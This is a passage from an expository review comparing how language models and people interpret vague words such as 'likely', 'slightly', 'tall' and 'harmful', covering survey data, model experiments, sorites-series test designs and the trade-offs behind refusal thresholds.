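Wong and colleagues suggest a case that would test this for quantifiers. Twenty people at a conference are not many, but twenty toddlers there might be. The count, the scene and the word stay the same, and only the expected number changes. If people's threshold for "many" fell from 200 to 10 when the question was about toddlers instead of adults, a human-like model's threshold should fall by a similar amount.

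## Words for likelihood and degree turned into numbers

In the experiments on "warm" and "many", researchers gave people and models a quantity and asked whether a word fitted it. People and models sometimes have to do the reverse and turn a vague word into a number, as when a patient reads that a side effect is "unlikely" or a user tells an assistant to raise a budget "slightly".

That number differs from the word's threshold because it depends on what the listener already believes as well as on the word, and the two influences are hard to separate. The listener in the earlier example, who heard that a man was "tall", would estimate his height at about 182 cm on average, although the average threshold was 180 cm. If she had expected a taller man from the start, she would have given a higher number with the same understanding of "tall".

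### How people read "likely", "unlikely" and "possible"

People roughly agree on what "likely" and "unlikely" mean. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* puts "likely" at around 70% and "unlikely" at 30% or less. In *Perception of Probability Words*, a 2019 online survey from the University of Illinois, the middle half of the answers for "unlikely" ran from 10% to 30%. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compared the average numbers given for 52 expressions across 20 studies of students, doctors, science writers and others. Most averages varied only modestly from study to study.

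"Possible" was the exception, because it meant different things to different people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes a split between people who put it near 0% and people who put it near 50%, with an average of about 37%. The average is misleading here, because if a quarter of people said 0% and the rest said 50%, it would be 37.5%, a number that nobody gave. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports a range of 17% to 89% and an average of 42%. Some of the disagreement probably arises because "possible" can mean "not ruled out", which is true of almost anything.

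Official definitions do not remove the disagreement. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest, best and highest probability the writers could have meant. They compared each person's range with the official one by dividing the overlap by the total span of the two ranges, so 1–15% against 5–20% scores 10/19, or 53%. The average score was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the official numbers followed in brackets.

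People give the same likelihood word a higher number when the event is common or its consequences are severe, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*.

### Models' numbers for a speaker's words

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tried to keep readers' own beliefs from influencing their answers. They showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought the statement was, in steps of 5 from 0 to 100. Nobody could know whether Maria's boss had two pets. The sentences used 14 expressions of uncertainty, and each person saw each one twice. The researchers then gave ten models the same task.

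Eight of the ten models gave higher numbers to expressions that people treat as more certain. The exceptions were two small models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B. The mean absolute error, here the average distance between a model's mean number for an expression and people's, was 4.1 points for Gemini, 4.6 for GPT-4 and 21.4 for OLMo. Random answers would give an error of about 25 points.

The models' answers varied less than people's. This was partly because the models were run at temperature 0, but GPT-4's answers did not become more varied at temperature 1.

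The narrow spread also raised the models' scores on the study's main measure, which scores each answer by the share of people who chose the same number. Seven models scored significantly higher than the average person. Suppose 40% of people say that "likely" means 70%, 30% say 60% and 30% say 80%. A model that always answers 70% scores 0.40, while a model that reproduces the human spread exactly scores 0.34 (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²). The high scores therefore show that these models were good at giving the most common human answer, but not that they had learned how much people differ.

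Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared models with 123 people on 17 expressions and found significant differences for 11 of them in GPT-3.5 and 12 in GPT-4. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points away from people's, and its medians for "probable" and "unlikely" were 10 points away. It matched people on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". These findings are compatible with Belem and colleagues' results, because an average error of 5 points can include much larger errors on a few words. In some tests, the models gave the same number every time for expressions such as "highly unlikely", while people's answers varied.

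### The effect of prior belief

Belem and colleagues then replaced the statements about the boss's pets with statements of general knowledge. They wrote true statements from the correct answers to 30 easy trivia questions and false ones from the incorrect answers. If Maria believes it is likely that Lima is the capital of Peru, the right answer is still a number that reflects Maria's confidence, and the reader's own knowledge of Peru should make little difference.

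The six models that had done best gave likelihood expressions numbers that averaged 7.0 points lower in false statements than in true ones, a much larger gap than people showed. For "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. If both figures are averages over the same models, "possible" alone accounts for about half of the overall gap, since 49.5 points divided among 14 expressions is 3.5. A large gap makes sense for this word, because "possible" fits almost any probability and so leaves the most room for prior belief.

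Belem and colleagues regard this as a failure of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what someone else believes. A small gap would be reasonable. People are more often confident about true trivia than false trivia, so someone who calls it "possible" that Lima is the capital of Peru probably leans towards believing it. But the human participants could reason the same way, and their gap was much smaller.

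The effect also appeared with 400 more statements taken from school science questions, where nine of the ten models showed a significant gap of 6 to 17 points. At temperature 1, the gaps on the original 60 statements were about 11 points for GPT-4o, 12 for GPT-4 and 28 for ChatGPT.

The same distortion can appear when nobody asks for a number. In June 2024 the researchers gave ChatGPT two nearly identical passages and asked for a headline for each. In one, scientists thought it "probable" that human activity was the main driver of climate change. In the other, they thought it "probable" that early vaccination increased the chances of autism. The first headline described what scientists "conclude", and the second described a study that "suggests" a "possible link". The second headline does not match its passage, though many editors would approve of it.

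### Two follow-ups from 2026

It is unclear whether newer models still show this distortion. Two studies from 2026 followed up on Belem and colleagues' work, but neither compared the numbers for true and false statements.

Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, eleven expressions with no speaker or statement, and asked for the probability of an event described by each one. They asked ten times per expression and compared the averages with the human averages from Mosteller and Youtz. As a group, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave close to the expected numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

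The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 in the models and 37 in people. The instructions described 50 as a coin flip, which may have contributed, but the researchers did not try other wordings. A model that answers 51 may also agree well with the people who put "possible" near 50% and differ only from those who put it near zero.

The models' numbers were also more symmetrical. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, compared with 85 for people. Models gave higher numbers than people did to both negative and positive words. The gap averaged only 2.1 points more for negative words, which the paper's abstract emphasises, and this difference was barely significant.

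Asking models to explain their answers usually made the answers more consistent, but it had the opposite effect on "possible" for several of OpenAI's stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. These models gave nearly the same number every time when asked for a number alone, and much more varied numbers when they also had to explain it. A model can therefore give a consistent number for a word that it interprets in more than one way.

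In a second experiment, Petridis and colleagues gave a model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word stood for. A model might turn 72 into "likely" and "likely" into 75, an error of 3 points. Some error is unavoidable, because a model that uses only *k* evenly spaced numbers will be off by 25/*k* points on average, which is 5 points if it uses five numbers and 25 if it always answers 50.

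| Model | Average round-trip error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |

The stronger models use words for likelihood and degree coherently in both directions. Four of the smaller models did worse than if they had answered 50 every time.

The other follow-up, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* by Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), examined how models use such words about their own answers. The researchers combined earlier human data into a table of values for 115 expressions. They asked models to answer questions using these kinds of words, and fitted a number to each word so that the numbers predicted which answers were right. For GPT-4o on science questions, the fitted values were 0.677 for "almost certain", 0.355 for "very likely" and 0.000 for "likely". The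 human values were 0.920, 0.853 and 0.655.

The values in the published comparison run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers rescaled them. If so, the 0.000 for "likely" means that the word had the lowest score, not that answers containing it were never right. The fitted numbers also do not show how GPT-4o interprets a word. The model could output 70% when asked what "likely" means and still use the word mostly in wrong answers. There is also little reason to expect the same values on other questions, since *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the ranking of such words by accuracy changed from one dataset to another.

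The most relevant newer evidence on prior belief is indirect. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave 18 open models false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 styles. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were less willing to accept the claims, which shows that they relied more on their own knowledge. But a model can reject a claim and still report correctly how sure the speaker was. Repeating Belem and colleagues' experiment with current models would settle whether the models' own beliefs affect those reports.

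### Ten degree words and one allocation

A model may have to turn a word such as "slightly" or "drastically" into a number and act on it. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Daniel Tabach tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, on an invented planning task. A team divided its time between three activities, and the model could change the shares through a software tool. Each instruction used one of ten degree words, as in "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation". Tabach ran each instruction 30 times at temperature 0 and 30 times at 0.7. There were 6,620 runs in total, including those where the instruction also stated the current share.

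At temperature 0, the ten words produced only five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" gave 50% in every one of their 30 runs. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than any of the four weaker words. Tabach suggests the model took it as a call for restraint. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" gave between 60% and 70%, with "considerably" above "substantially". "Drastically" and "dramatically" both gave 70%.

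The Spearman correlation between the intended strength of the words and the model's numbers was still 0.845, but a correlation that high does little to guarantee a good match. The table shows this using Tabach's ordering of the words and an invented model that gives only two numbers. Tied words each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

| Words | Rank by intended strength | Invented model's answer | Rank of answer |
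|---|---|---|---|
| slightly, marginally | 1.5 | 50% | 3 |
| somewhat, mildly | 3.5 | 50% | 3 |
| moderately | 5 | 50% | 3 |
| considerably, substantially | 6.5 | 70% | 8 |
| significantly | 8 | 70% | 8 |
| drastically, dramatically | 9.5 | 70% | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns of ranks is 0.88, higher than Haiku's. Tabach's ordering places one word above another in 41 pairs, and the invented model gives both words the same value in 16 of them. But it never reverses a pair, and a rank correlation penalises reversals much more than ties. Haiku scored lower with five values largely because it put "moderately" below four weaker words. Counting the distinct answers, or the pairs a model fails to separate, would show the lost distinctions directly.

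The 50% may not be an interpretation of "slightly". These instructions left out how much time the architects already spent on innovation, which the model would need to calculate a slight increase. Tabach also did not test an instruction without a degree word, such as "spend more time on innovation". If that also produced 50%, the four weak words would have had no effect.

When the instruction included the current share, the model separated weak and strong words better, as long as that share was low enough to leave room for an increase. From a starting share of 0% or 5%, strong words led to shares about 40 percentage points higher than weak words, and the rank correlation rose above 0.91. The difference fell to 5 points at a starting share of 50%. At 75%, all ten words, including "slightly" and "drastically", gave a median of 80%.

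Tabach also reports that the starting share explained about ten times as much of the variation in his main measure, the final share, as the word did. Much of that difference is arithmetic, because any increase from 75% ends above 75%, whatever the word means. The narrowing gap between weak and strong words is better evidence that the model responded less to the word as the starting share rose.

### Abrupt changes near the limit

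At a starting share of 89%, the five weakest words always led to a small increase, but some stronger words no longer did. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" led to no increase in any of their 30 runs, and "dramatically" led to none in 29 of 30. The model usually replied that the shares had to add up to 100%. Among the strong words, only "drastically" still usually led to an increase, in 28 of 30 runs, with a median share of 91.2%.

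Tabach's explanation is that the model interpreted "drastically" as "as much as possible", which it could still do, but interpreted the other strong words as a large increase that no longer fitted. That is a sensible way to treat an impossible request, but it does not explain why the model treated "dramatically" and "drastically" differently. A user who swapped one for the other would have no reason to expect the model to go from acting to refusing. At temperature 0.7, the model still left the share unchanged in 103 of 300 runs, compared with 121 at temperature 0.

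Tabach had no human participants, so his results don't show that Haiku uses degree words differently from people. He chose the order of the words himself, and people might not agree that "somewhat" is stronger than "marginally". People also favour a few round numbers. In an online quiz on likelihood phrases with more than 5,000 participants, more than half of the estimates were multiples of 10, as Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. Tabach plans to give the ten words to people, which would show whether they too treat "slightly" and "mildly" as the same instruction.

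The results also come from one small model and one invented task, in which every instruction asked for an increase. In Petridis and colleagues' round-trip test, the same Haiku model had more than twice the error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, so larger models might separate degree words better. The behaviour near the limit may depend even more on the task, because the three shares had to add up to 100%, so raising one took time from the others. A request to dim a light "drastically" involves no such trade-off.

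## Sorites series and contradictory answers about borderline cases

Most of the experiments so far presented cases separately or in no particular order. A sorites series puts the cases in order, which allows two different tests. A model can read the sorites argument and explain what is wrong with it, or it can judge the cases one after another and change its answer at some point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) calls the second task a "forced march" because each answer seems to commit the speaker to giving the same answer for the next case.

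The first task is easy for language models. LLMpedia's *Sorites paradox* is an encyclopedia article that Llama 3.3 70B wrote without looking anything up. On a web page from the company Opper, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large both answered that there is no precise criterion for when grains of sand become a pile, and both named the sorites paradox. Systems trained on philosophy texts should be able to do this, and it reveals little about how they use "heap". Many people use the word competently without having heard of the paradox, and a model that explains vagueness well might still start using "heap" at exactly 1,000 grains every time.

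### How people judge a series

If people followed the reasoning of the sorites paradox, they would apply a word to every case in a series. Huang (2012), in *Manifestation of Vagueness in Language Use*, tested this with 40 native English speakers at Cambridge. They saw sets of objects that ran in small steps from clear cases to clear non-cases, and picked out the ones a word applied to, such as the leaves they considered withered. They stopped somewhere in the borderline area, though not all at the same point, instead of applying the word to the whole set.

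Huang showed participants each set all at once and in random order, so they could compare any leaf with the clear cases at both ends, which a forced march does not allow. The experiment therefore shows that sorites reasoning has little influence on ordinary sorting, but people might still be vulnerable to it when they have to judge a series one step at a time. In a second experiment, participants' verdicts on the same borderline object varied with how closely it resembled the clear cases around it.

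When people judge cases one after another, the order affects their answers. Suppose someone judges a row of men from tallest to shortest and stops saying "tall" at 177 cm, then judges them from shortest to tallest and starts saying "tall" at 183 cm. Both times she keeps her first answer for the men between those heights, which psychologists call hysteresis. In the opposite pattern, enhanced contrast, she switches early, at 183 cm on the way down and 177 cm on the way up.

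The philosopher Diana Raffman reports both patterns in *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* (2017), using an experiment that changed only the order of the cases. *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* tested for hysteresis with coloured squares between green and blue and between yellow and orange. It found enhanced contrast instead, both when people chose between two colour names and when they answered yes or no.

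Contrast also occurs outside colour vision. Hampton, Estes and Simmons, in *Comparison and Contrast in Perceptual Categorization*, found that people who categorised two colours together tended to shift their judgement of one away from their judgement of the other. The same happened with pictures from everyday categories. A language model that reads heights as text could therefore show a similar effect. But human experiments have found both hysteresis and enhanced contrast, so neither alone would make a model human-like.

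### "Tall and not tall"

People also accept contradictions about borderline cases. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 people a picture of five suspects of different heights in a police line-up, not arranged by height. For each suspect, participants marked four statements as true, false or "can't tell". The table gives the percentage who marked each statement true. The figures are as reprinted in Sozzo (2018), *A Quantum Probability Explanation in Fock Space for Borderline Contradictions*, with heights converted to centimetres.

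| Height | "Tall" | "Not tall" | "Tall and not tall" | "Neither tall nor not tall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 163 cm | 1.3 | 94.7 | 14.5 | 27.6 |
| 170 cm | 5.3 | 78.9 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| 180 cm | 46.1 | 25.0 | 44.7 | 53.9 |
| 188 cm | 80.3 | 9.2 | 28.9 | 36.9 |
| 198 cm | 98.7 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 6.6 |

In classical logic, the statements in the last two columns are false of everyone. Yet about half the participants accepted them for the man of 180 cm, and far fewer did so for the tallest and shortest men, a pattern that carelessness would not produce.

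At 180 cm, 34 people accepted "tall and not tall" but only 19 accepted "not tall", so at least 15 people accepted the whole statement without accepting that part of it. This is a problem for the version of fuzzy logic in which "and" takes the lower of two values. In that version, "not tall" is always at least as true as "tall and not tall", so someone who accepts every statement that reaches a fixed degree of truth would accept "not tall" whenever they accept "tall and not tall".

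Alxatib and Pelletier combine supervaluationism with its mirror image, subvaluationism, which counts a statement as true if it is true on at least one acceptable way of making the word precise. Égré offers a simpler explanation, that people perceive height with some noise and can shift their criterion. "Clearly tall" has a stricter criterion than "tall", so someone might accept "tall and not tall" by reading it as roughly "tall, but not clearly tall". Sozzo fits the answers well with a formula from quantum probability, but the formula has two adjustable numbers for each height, and each pair has to match only one percentage, so the good fit is weak evidence for it.

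The table also shows that 44.7% of participants marked "tall" as false for the man of 180 cm, while only 25.0% marked "not tall" as true. Since people's answers to the two forms don't match, an experimenter who reverses a question to check a model for a bias towards "yes" can't assume that the model's answers should match.

Even a neutral-sounding question can affect the answers. In 1999, Bonini and colleagues asked one group of Italians for the smallest height at which it is true to call a man tall, and another group for the greatest height at which it is false. The averages were 179.6 cm and 164.1 cm. The researchers found similar gaps for boundaries that are exact but unknown, such as the average height of Italian men, and took this as support for epistemicism. In *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach object that the question presupposes a smallest height. Its wording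 also let cautious people give a safe figure such as 200 cm, since a man of at least that height is certainly tall. They tested the original and clearer versions on 713 Canadian students and got very different results with the clearer ones. Some students left the questions blank or wrote that they were absurd.

Serchuk and colleagues also tested different forms of negation, because "John is not tall" and "It is not the case that John is tall" may mean different things when John is a borderline case. A test of models should keep the form of negation constant. It also should not ask for the cut-off directly, because a model would probably give a number even if its use of the word had no cut-off.

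### Heaps, truth scores and earlier answers

In 2025, a hobbyist, vuciv, ran the experiment closest to a sorites series. *When Do LLMs Think a pile of sand becomes a heap?* measured the probabilities that several models gave to "yes" and "no" for piles of 1 to 100 million grains. Asking "Is this a heap?" directly did not work, because the models agreed with whatever the question suggested. Adding worked examples to the prompt produced S-shaped curves for most models, including ones from Mistral and DeepSeek. Llama 3 8B was the exception, with probabilities between about 0.35 and 0.55 across almost the entire range.

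The S-shaped curves are hard to interpret because worked examples can create the pattern that the experimenter hopes to find. If a prompt gives "no" for a few grains and "yes" for a million, a model can produce a smooth curve just by filling in the middle. To test for this, one would have to move the examples and see whether the curve moved with them. The author considers Llama's uncertainty the most "philosophically honest" reflection of how people use the word, but people are not uncertain about one grain. A model that gives nearly the same answer for one grain and for 100 million has failed on the clear cases, and its results look more like noise than vagueness.

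Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, asked four older OpenAI models to give statements three separate scores from 0 to 1, for how true, how false and how indeterminate they are. In principle, this could distinguish cases that would get the same single probability. A probability of 0.5 for "he is tall" could mean that the statement is partly true and partly false, or that nothing settles whether he is tall.

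The researchers used one vague sentence, "John is 1.75 meters tall, therefore John is tall". Its average scores across 20 answers were 0.562 for truth, 0.345 for indeterminacy and 0.242 for falsity. The sentence "The number of stars in the universe is even" scored 0.160 for truth and 0.865 for indeterminacy, so the models at least distinguished a borderline case from an unknown fact.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache put more weight on the finding that the three scores often added up to more than 1. This happened in 12 of the 20 answers about John and in 66 of 100 answers overall, which they compare with a chance rate of 50%. The correct chance rate is 83%, because three random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to 1 or less only one time in six. The models' scores therefore exceeded 1 less often than random numbers would. A replication with other companies' models, which the paper cites as confirmation,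 found a rate of 84%, almost exactly the chance rate. The prompt also told the models that the scores did not need to add up to 1, and the researchers accept that this partly explains the results.

Letting the models score each answer separately made little difference for the sentence about John. When their probabilities had to add up to 1, the models averaged 0.450 for true and 0.305 for uncertain, which leaves 0.245 for false. Dividing the separate scores by their total gives nearly the same result: 0.49, 0.30 and 0.21. Separate scores would be more useful across a range of heights, because they could show whether indeterminacy peaks in the borderline region, as acceptance of "neither" does in people. The sentence should also drop the word "therefore", which makes the model judge an inference as well as a man's height.

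There is better evidence on how a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had 12 models judge whether pieces of code were ready for use, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy, with 63 items in total. The models judged each item in a new conversation and again after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers, where the answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split.

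The earlier exchanges reversed the model's usual verdict in 15.3% of comparisons. The shift was more than twice as large for items that had received clearly mixed answers in new conversations as for items that had always received the same answer. Five earlier exchanges had about as much effect as fifty. Verdicts reversed most often for code, in 29% of comparisons, and least often for meals, in 6%. Human raters also agreed least about which pieces of code were borderline and most about which meals were.

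The direction of the shift is unclear. Temkit concludes that any history, even a balanced one, pushes models towards "no". But by the paper's definition of its bias score, the negative averages for balanced and mostly "no" histories mean a shift towards "yes". In a follow-up on code with two small models, every history tested also raised the probability of "yes". The items also did not form a series, so the results cannot show hysteresis or enhanced contrast.

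There is therefore very little evidence on models. No one appears to have published an experiment that takes language models through an ordered series in both directions and compares their answers with people's, or one that tests how models respond to "tall and not tall" across a range of heights.

### A test with twenty heights

A simple but adequate test would ask a model whether a man is tall at each of 20 heights, from 161 cm to 199 cm in steps of 2 cm. The experimenter would first ask about each height 100 times at a temperature of 1, each time in a new conversation. The experimenter would then run 300 conversations that each cover all 20 heights, 100 in rising order, 100 in falling order and 100 in random order. The same design would work for any word whose cases can form a series, such as "harmful" applied to prompts of rising harmfulness.

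The separate conversations give an applicability curve that earlier answers cannot influence. If the curve has a midpoint of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm, as in the earlier example, 100 answers per height would locate the midpoint to within about half a centimetre.

Separate conversations cannot show whether a model keeps to one standard while it judges a whole series. For that, the experimenter arranges the 20 answers from one conversation by height and counts how often neighbouring answers differ. If neighbouring heights have probabilities p and q of a "yes", and the model draws each answer independently, the chance that their answers differ is

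p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Adding this up over the 19 pairs of neighbours gives the expected number of changes. The table assumes that order has no effect.

| How the model answers | Separate conversations | Changes of answer in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | A step from 0 to 1 | Exactly 1, always at the same height |
| Graded boundary, each answer drawn independently | An S-shaped curve | 2.9 on average, mostly near 180 cm |
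| Graded boundary, one threshold per conversation | An S-shaped curve | Exactly 1, at a height that varies between conversations |
| Mere noise | A flat line at 0.5 | 9.5 on average, anywhere in the series |

The two graded models produce identical curves in separate conversations, so they can be distinguished only in the single conversations. The location of the changes helps to identify noise, because about 87% of the changes fall between 173 cm and 187 cm with a graded boundary and independent answers, compared with only 37% with noise.

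To compare rising and falling order, the experimenter should have the model judge all 20 heights in every run and compare the complete curves. Stopping each run at the first change of answer and treating that as the switch point can create a false order effect. In rising order, every height below the 180 cm midpoint has some chance of a "yes", and these chances add up, so the first "yes" tends to come before the midpoint. If the answers are independent, the first change comes at about 177 cm on average in rising order and 183 cm in falling order. This difference looks just like enhanced contrast, although the order has no influence on any answer.

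The model shows hysteresis if the falling curve lies to the left of the rising one, and enhanced contrast if it lies to the right. Temkit's results suggest that any earlier answers could also push a model towards "yes" or "no" regardless of order. Both curves would then shift in the same direction from the curve for separate conversations, and the distance between them would stay the same.

People need to do the same tasks. Participants can remember their earlier answers, so matching the separate conversations means asking each person about only one height. With 100 people per height, that takes 2,000 people. Other participants would judge the whole series in rising, falling or random order.

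The test should also ask about "tall and not tall" and "neither tall nor not tall" at every height, in separate conversations. A human-like model would accept both most often at middle heights. Accepting them equally at every height would suggest a bias towards "yes", and always rejecting them would suggest that the model applies a rule of logic that many people do not follow with borderline cases. Plain contradictions such as "He is 180 cm tall, but he isn't" would provide a control, since they should be judged unacceptable at any height. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), which examines a different paradox, uses sentences of this form ("P, but it isn't") and asks models in several wordings whether they make sense, and how acceptable they are on a scale from 1 to 7.

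In the ordered conversations, a model may recognise the paradox partway through and begin to explain it. Researchers should record such replies separately, not as "yes" or "no", because the model is no longer judging heights. The pattern is harder to spot in random order, so comparing random runs with ordered ones would help to show whether recognition also affects the answers of models that never mention the paradox.

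## "Harm" as a vague term: theory and comparison with human ratings

"Harmful" behaves like a vague predicate, as "tall" does, although no instrument ranks harms the way a tape measure ranks heights. Poisoning a well is clearly harmful, lending someone a book clearly is not, and telling a friend an unwelcome truth may be a borderline case. Developers depend on "harmful" far more than on "tall", because they train models to refuse harmful requests and build classifiers that label text as harmful or safe.

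There is a simple argument that models should apply "harm" by degrees.

1. Language models learn from text to apply ordinary words, such as "bird" and "many", by degrees.
2. They learn "harm" from the same text in the same way.
3. So they should apply "harm" by degrees too.

The evidence for the first premise is uneven. Models usually put cases in roughly the human order, but they often place the boundary elsewhere, and little is known about how wide their borderline regions are. At best, the argument supports a human-like ordering of harms more strongly than a human-like boundary. The second premise is true of pretraining but not of later training, in which developers use examples of harm and hardly ever examples of "tall". "Harm" also has several dimensions and several meanings, so a model could learn human usage well and still give answers that look nothing like the curve for "tall".

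### Open texture and moral vagueness

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann used "open texture" to mean that no definition of an ordinary word covers every case that might turn up. He imagined a creature that seemed to be a cat but later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after it died. "Cat" has few borderline cases in practice, but such a creature would be one. New technology regularly creates such cases for "harm". Suppose a company sells a program that talks in a dead man's voice, and his widow finds it comforting. The way people used "harm" before such programs existed doesn't settle whether the program harms him, her or nobody. A model has to extend the word to the new case, as people do, and there may be no human consensus to compare its answer with.

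Moral words also have sorites series. A neighbour who drills for one minute at night does no harm, one who drills all night for a year does, and no single extra minute seems to make the difference. The usual theories of vagueness apply here, but some philosophers think moral words need separate treatment. Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2016 that if moral facts hold independently of what anyone thinks, moral vagueness must lie in those facts themselves rather than in language or ignorance.

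If usage fixes the boundary of "harm", as it presumably does for "tall", the spread of human judgments is the right target for a model. If it doesn't, the ratings are only evidence about what is harmful, and the majority can be wrong. This can be true even if there are no independent moral facts. Most people in 1950 would probably have rated tobacco smoke in an office as harmless, and they would have been mistaken about its effects on the lungs. Wagner and Abend's warning against treating the spread of opinion as the truth therefore applies more to "harm" than to "tall". Comparing a model's ratings with human ratings shows whether it uses the word as people do, but does not settle whether its verdicts are right.

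### Several dimensions

Whether something is harmful depends on how severe the damage is, how likely it is, how many people it affects, who they are, and whether they agreed to the risk. A broken nose is more severe than a stolen umbrella, but a boxer has agreed to risk a broken nose.

People can weigh these dimensions differently, and then different cut-offs alone can't explain their disagreement. Suppose Ann and Ben both rate severity from 0 to 1. Ann multiplies severity by probability and calls anything above 0.1 harmful. Ben calls anything harmful if its severity is above 0.5 and its probability is at least 1 in 1,000. A stunt with a 1% chance of death has a severity of 1, so Ann's product is 0.01 and she says it isn't harmful, while Ben says it is. If a bruise has a severity of 0.2 and is certain to happen, Ann's product is 0.2, so she calls it harmful and Ben doesn't. Ann could agree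 with Ben about the stunt by lowering her threshold below 0.01, but she would still call the bruise harmful. This is the criterial vagueness that Verheyen and colleagues found in "sport", and it should be more common with "harm".

Researchers who need one scale have to choose the weights themselves. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which concerns the safety training of OpenAI's models, grades answers on four levels that combine severity with likelihood. An answer counts as "negligible" if even the worst outcome would be minor or if harm is extremely unlikely, and as "high" if the worst outcome would be severe. The published summary of the levels mentions neither consent nor the number of people affected, so by that summary a trivial annoyance is negligible whether it happens to one person or a million. Researchers can also avoid comparing different kinds of harm. In *BingoGuard*,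 Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) wrote separate severity rubrics for 11 topics and found that training a classifier on the resulting severity levels improved its detection of harmful content.

Ratings of moral wrongness are not a substitute for ratings of harm. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses short scenes that people had earlier rated for wrongness on a five-point scale. A professor who gives a student a bad grade out of dislike scored 3.7, slightly above the 3.6 for a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats. An American ambassador who jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans scored 2.8, although the joke has no obvious victim.

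### Two raters, two definitions

"Harm" also has several meanings. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two senses, a setback to a person's interests and a setback that also wrongs the person. A café that loses its customers to a better one is harmed only in the first sense. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) say that "harmful" can mean physically, emotionally or reputationally harmful. They add that choosing one meaning does not remove the vagueness, because it is often still unclear whether a case counts as, say, emotional harm.

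*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, a language widely spoken in northern Nigeria. Two fluent Hausa speakers independently judged all 128 answers. They agreed well on whether an answer was clinically correct, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, but poorly on whether it was harmful, with a kappa of 0.22. They gave the same harm verdict for 82.8% of the answers, but a kappa of 0.22 implies that they would have agreed on about 78% by chance, because both considered most of the answers harmless.

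Nearly all of the 22 disagreements concerned answers to emergency questions in which the model had produced unintelligible or evasive Hausa. One rater marked these answers as harmful because a person who urgently needed help would not have got it. The other looked for harmful content and found none. The researchers then adopted a rule that failing to convey the urgent advice in an emergency counts as harm, while gibberish in answer to a routine question does not. The five small models gave harmful answers to 38% of the Hausa questions under the original labels and 25% under the rule. The researchers still report 0.22 as the reliability of their harm ratings because the raters agreed only after they were given the rule.

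Stating a definition settled the disagreement, so it came mostly from ambiguity, not vagueness. Pooled answers alone would not have shown this, just as they cannot show whether people are unsure if chess is a sport or firmly divided about it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes similar problems among language models that label text as safe or unsafe. Some labels differ because a model judged the user's question instead of the reply, others because the policy is unclear, and others because values differ, for example about sexual content. A smooth curve for "harmful" could therefore result largely from confusion about the task and firm disagreement.

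Gur-Arieh and colleagues focus mainly on what happens when a model has to give one answer. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model settles on one legitimate meaning of a word without the discussion people would normally have about it. The verdict can hide both the other meanings and the cases that fitted none of them well. Experimenters can remedy this by specifying the kind of harm in the question, then checking whether the model's answers are still graded.

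### Refusal and the concept of harm

It is tempting to treat the requests that a model refuses as those it classifies as harmful. But a decision to refuse also depends on what a refusal costs, as a calculation by Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, makes clear. They consider a model that can answer a question or decline. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points, and an unnecessary refusal costs C points. If the model's answer is correct with probability p, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average and declining is worth −C. Answering is therefore the better choice when

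p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

If the penalty is 20 for a wrong answer and 2 for a refusal, the model should answer only when it is at least 86% sure. If the penalty for a refusal is 5, 71% is enough. The estimated damage from a wrong answer is the same in both cases. Lei and colleagues' formula is about errors, but the same reasoning applies to dangerous requests. Two companies could agree about how harmful a request is and still train their models to treat it differently if they penalize refusals differently.

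Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate perception from caution, offers a way to measure the two. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, H, and the share of harmless ones that it refuses, F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

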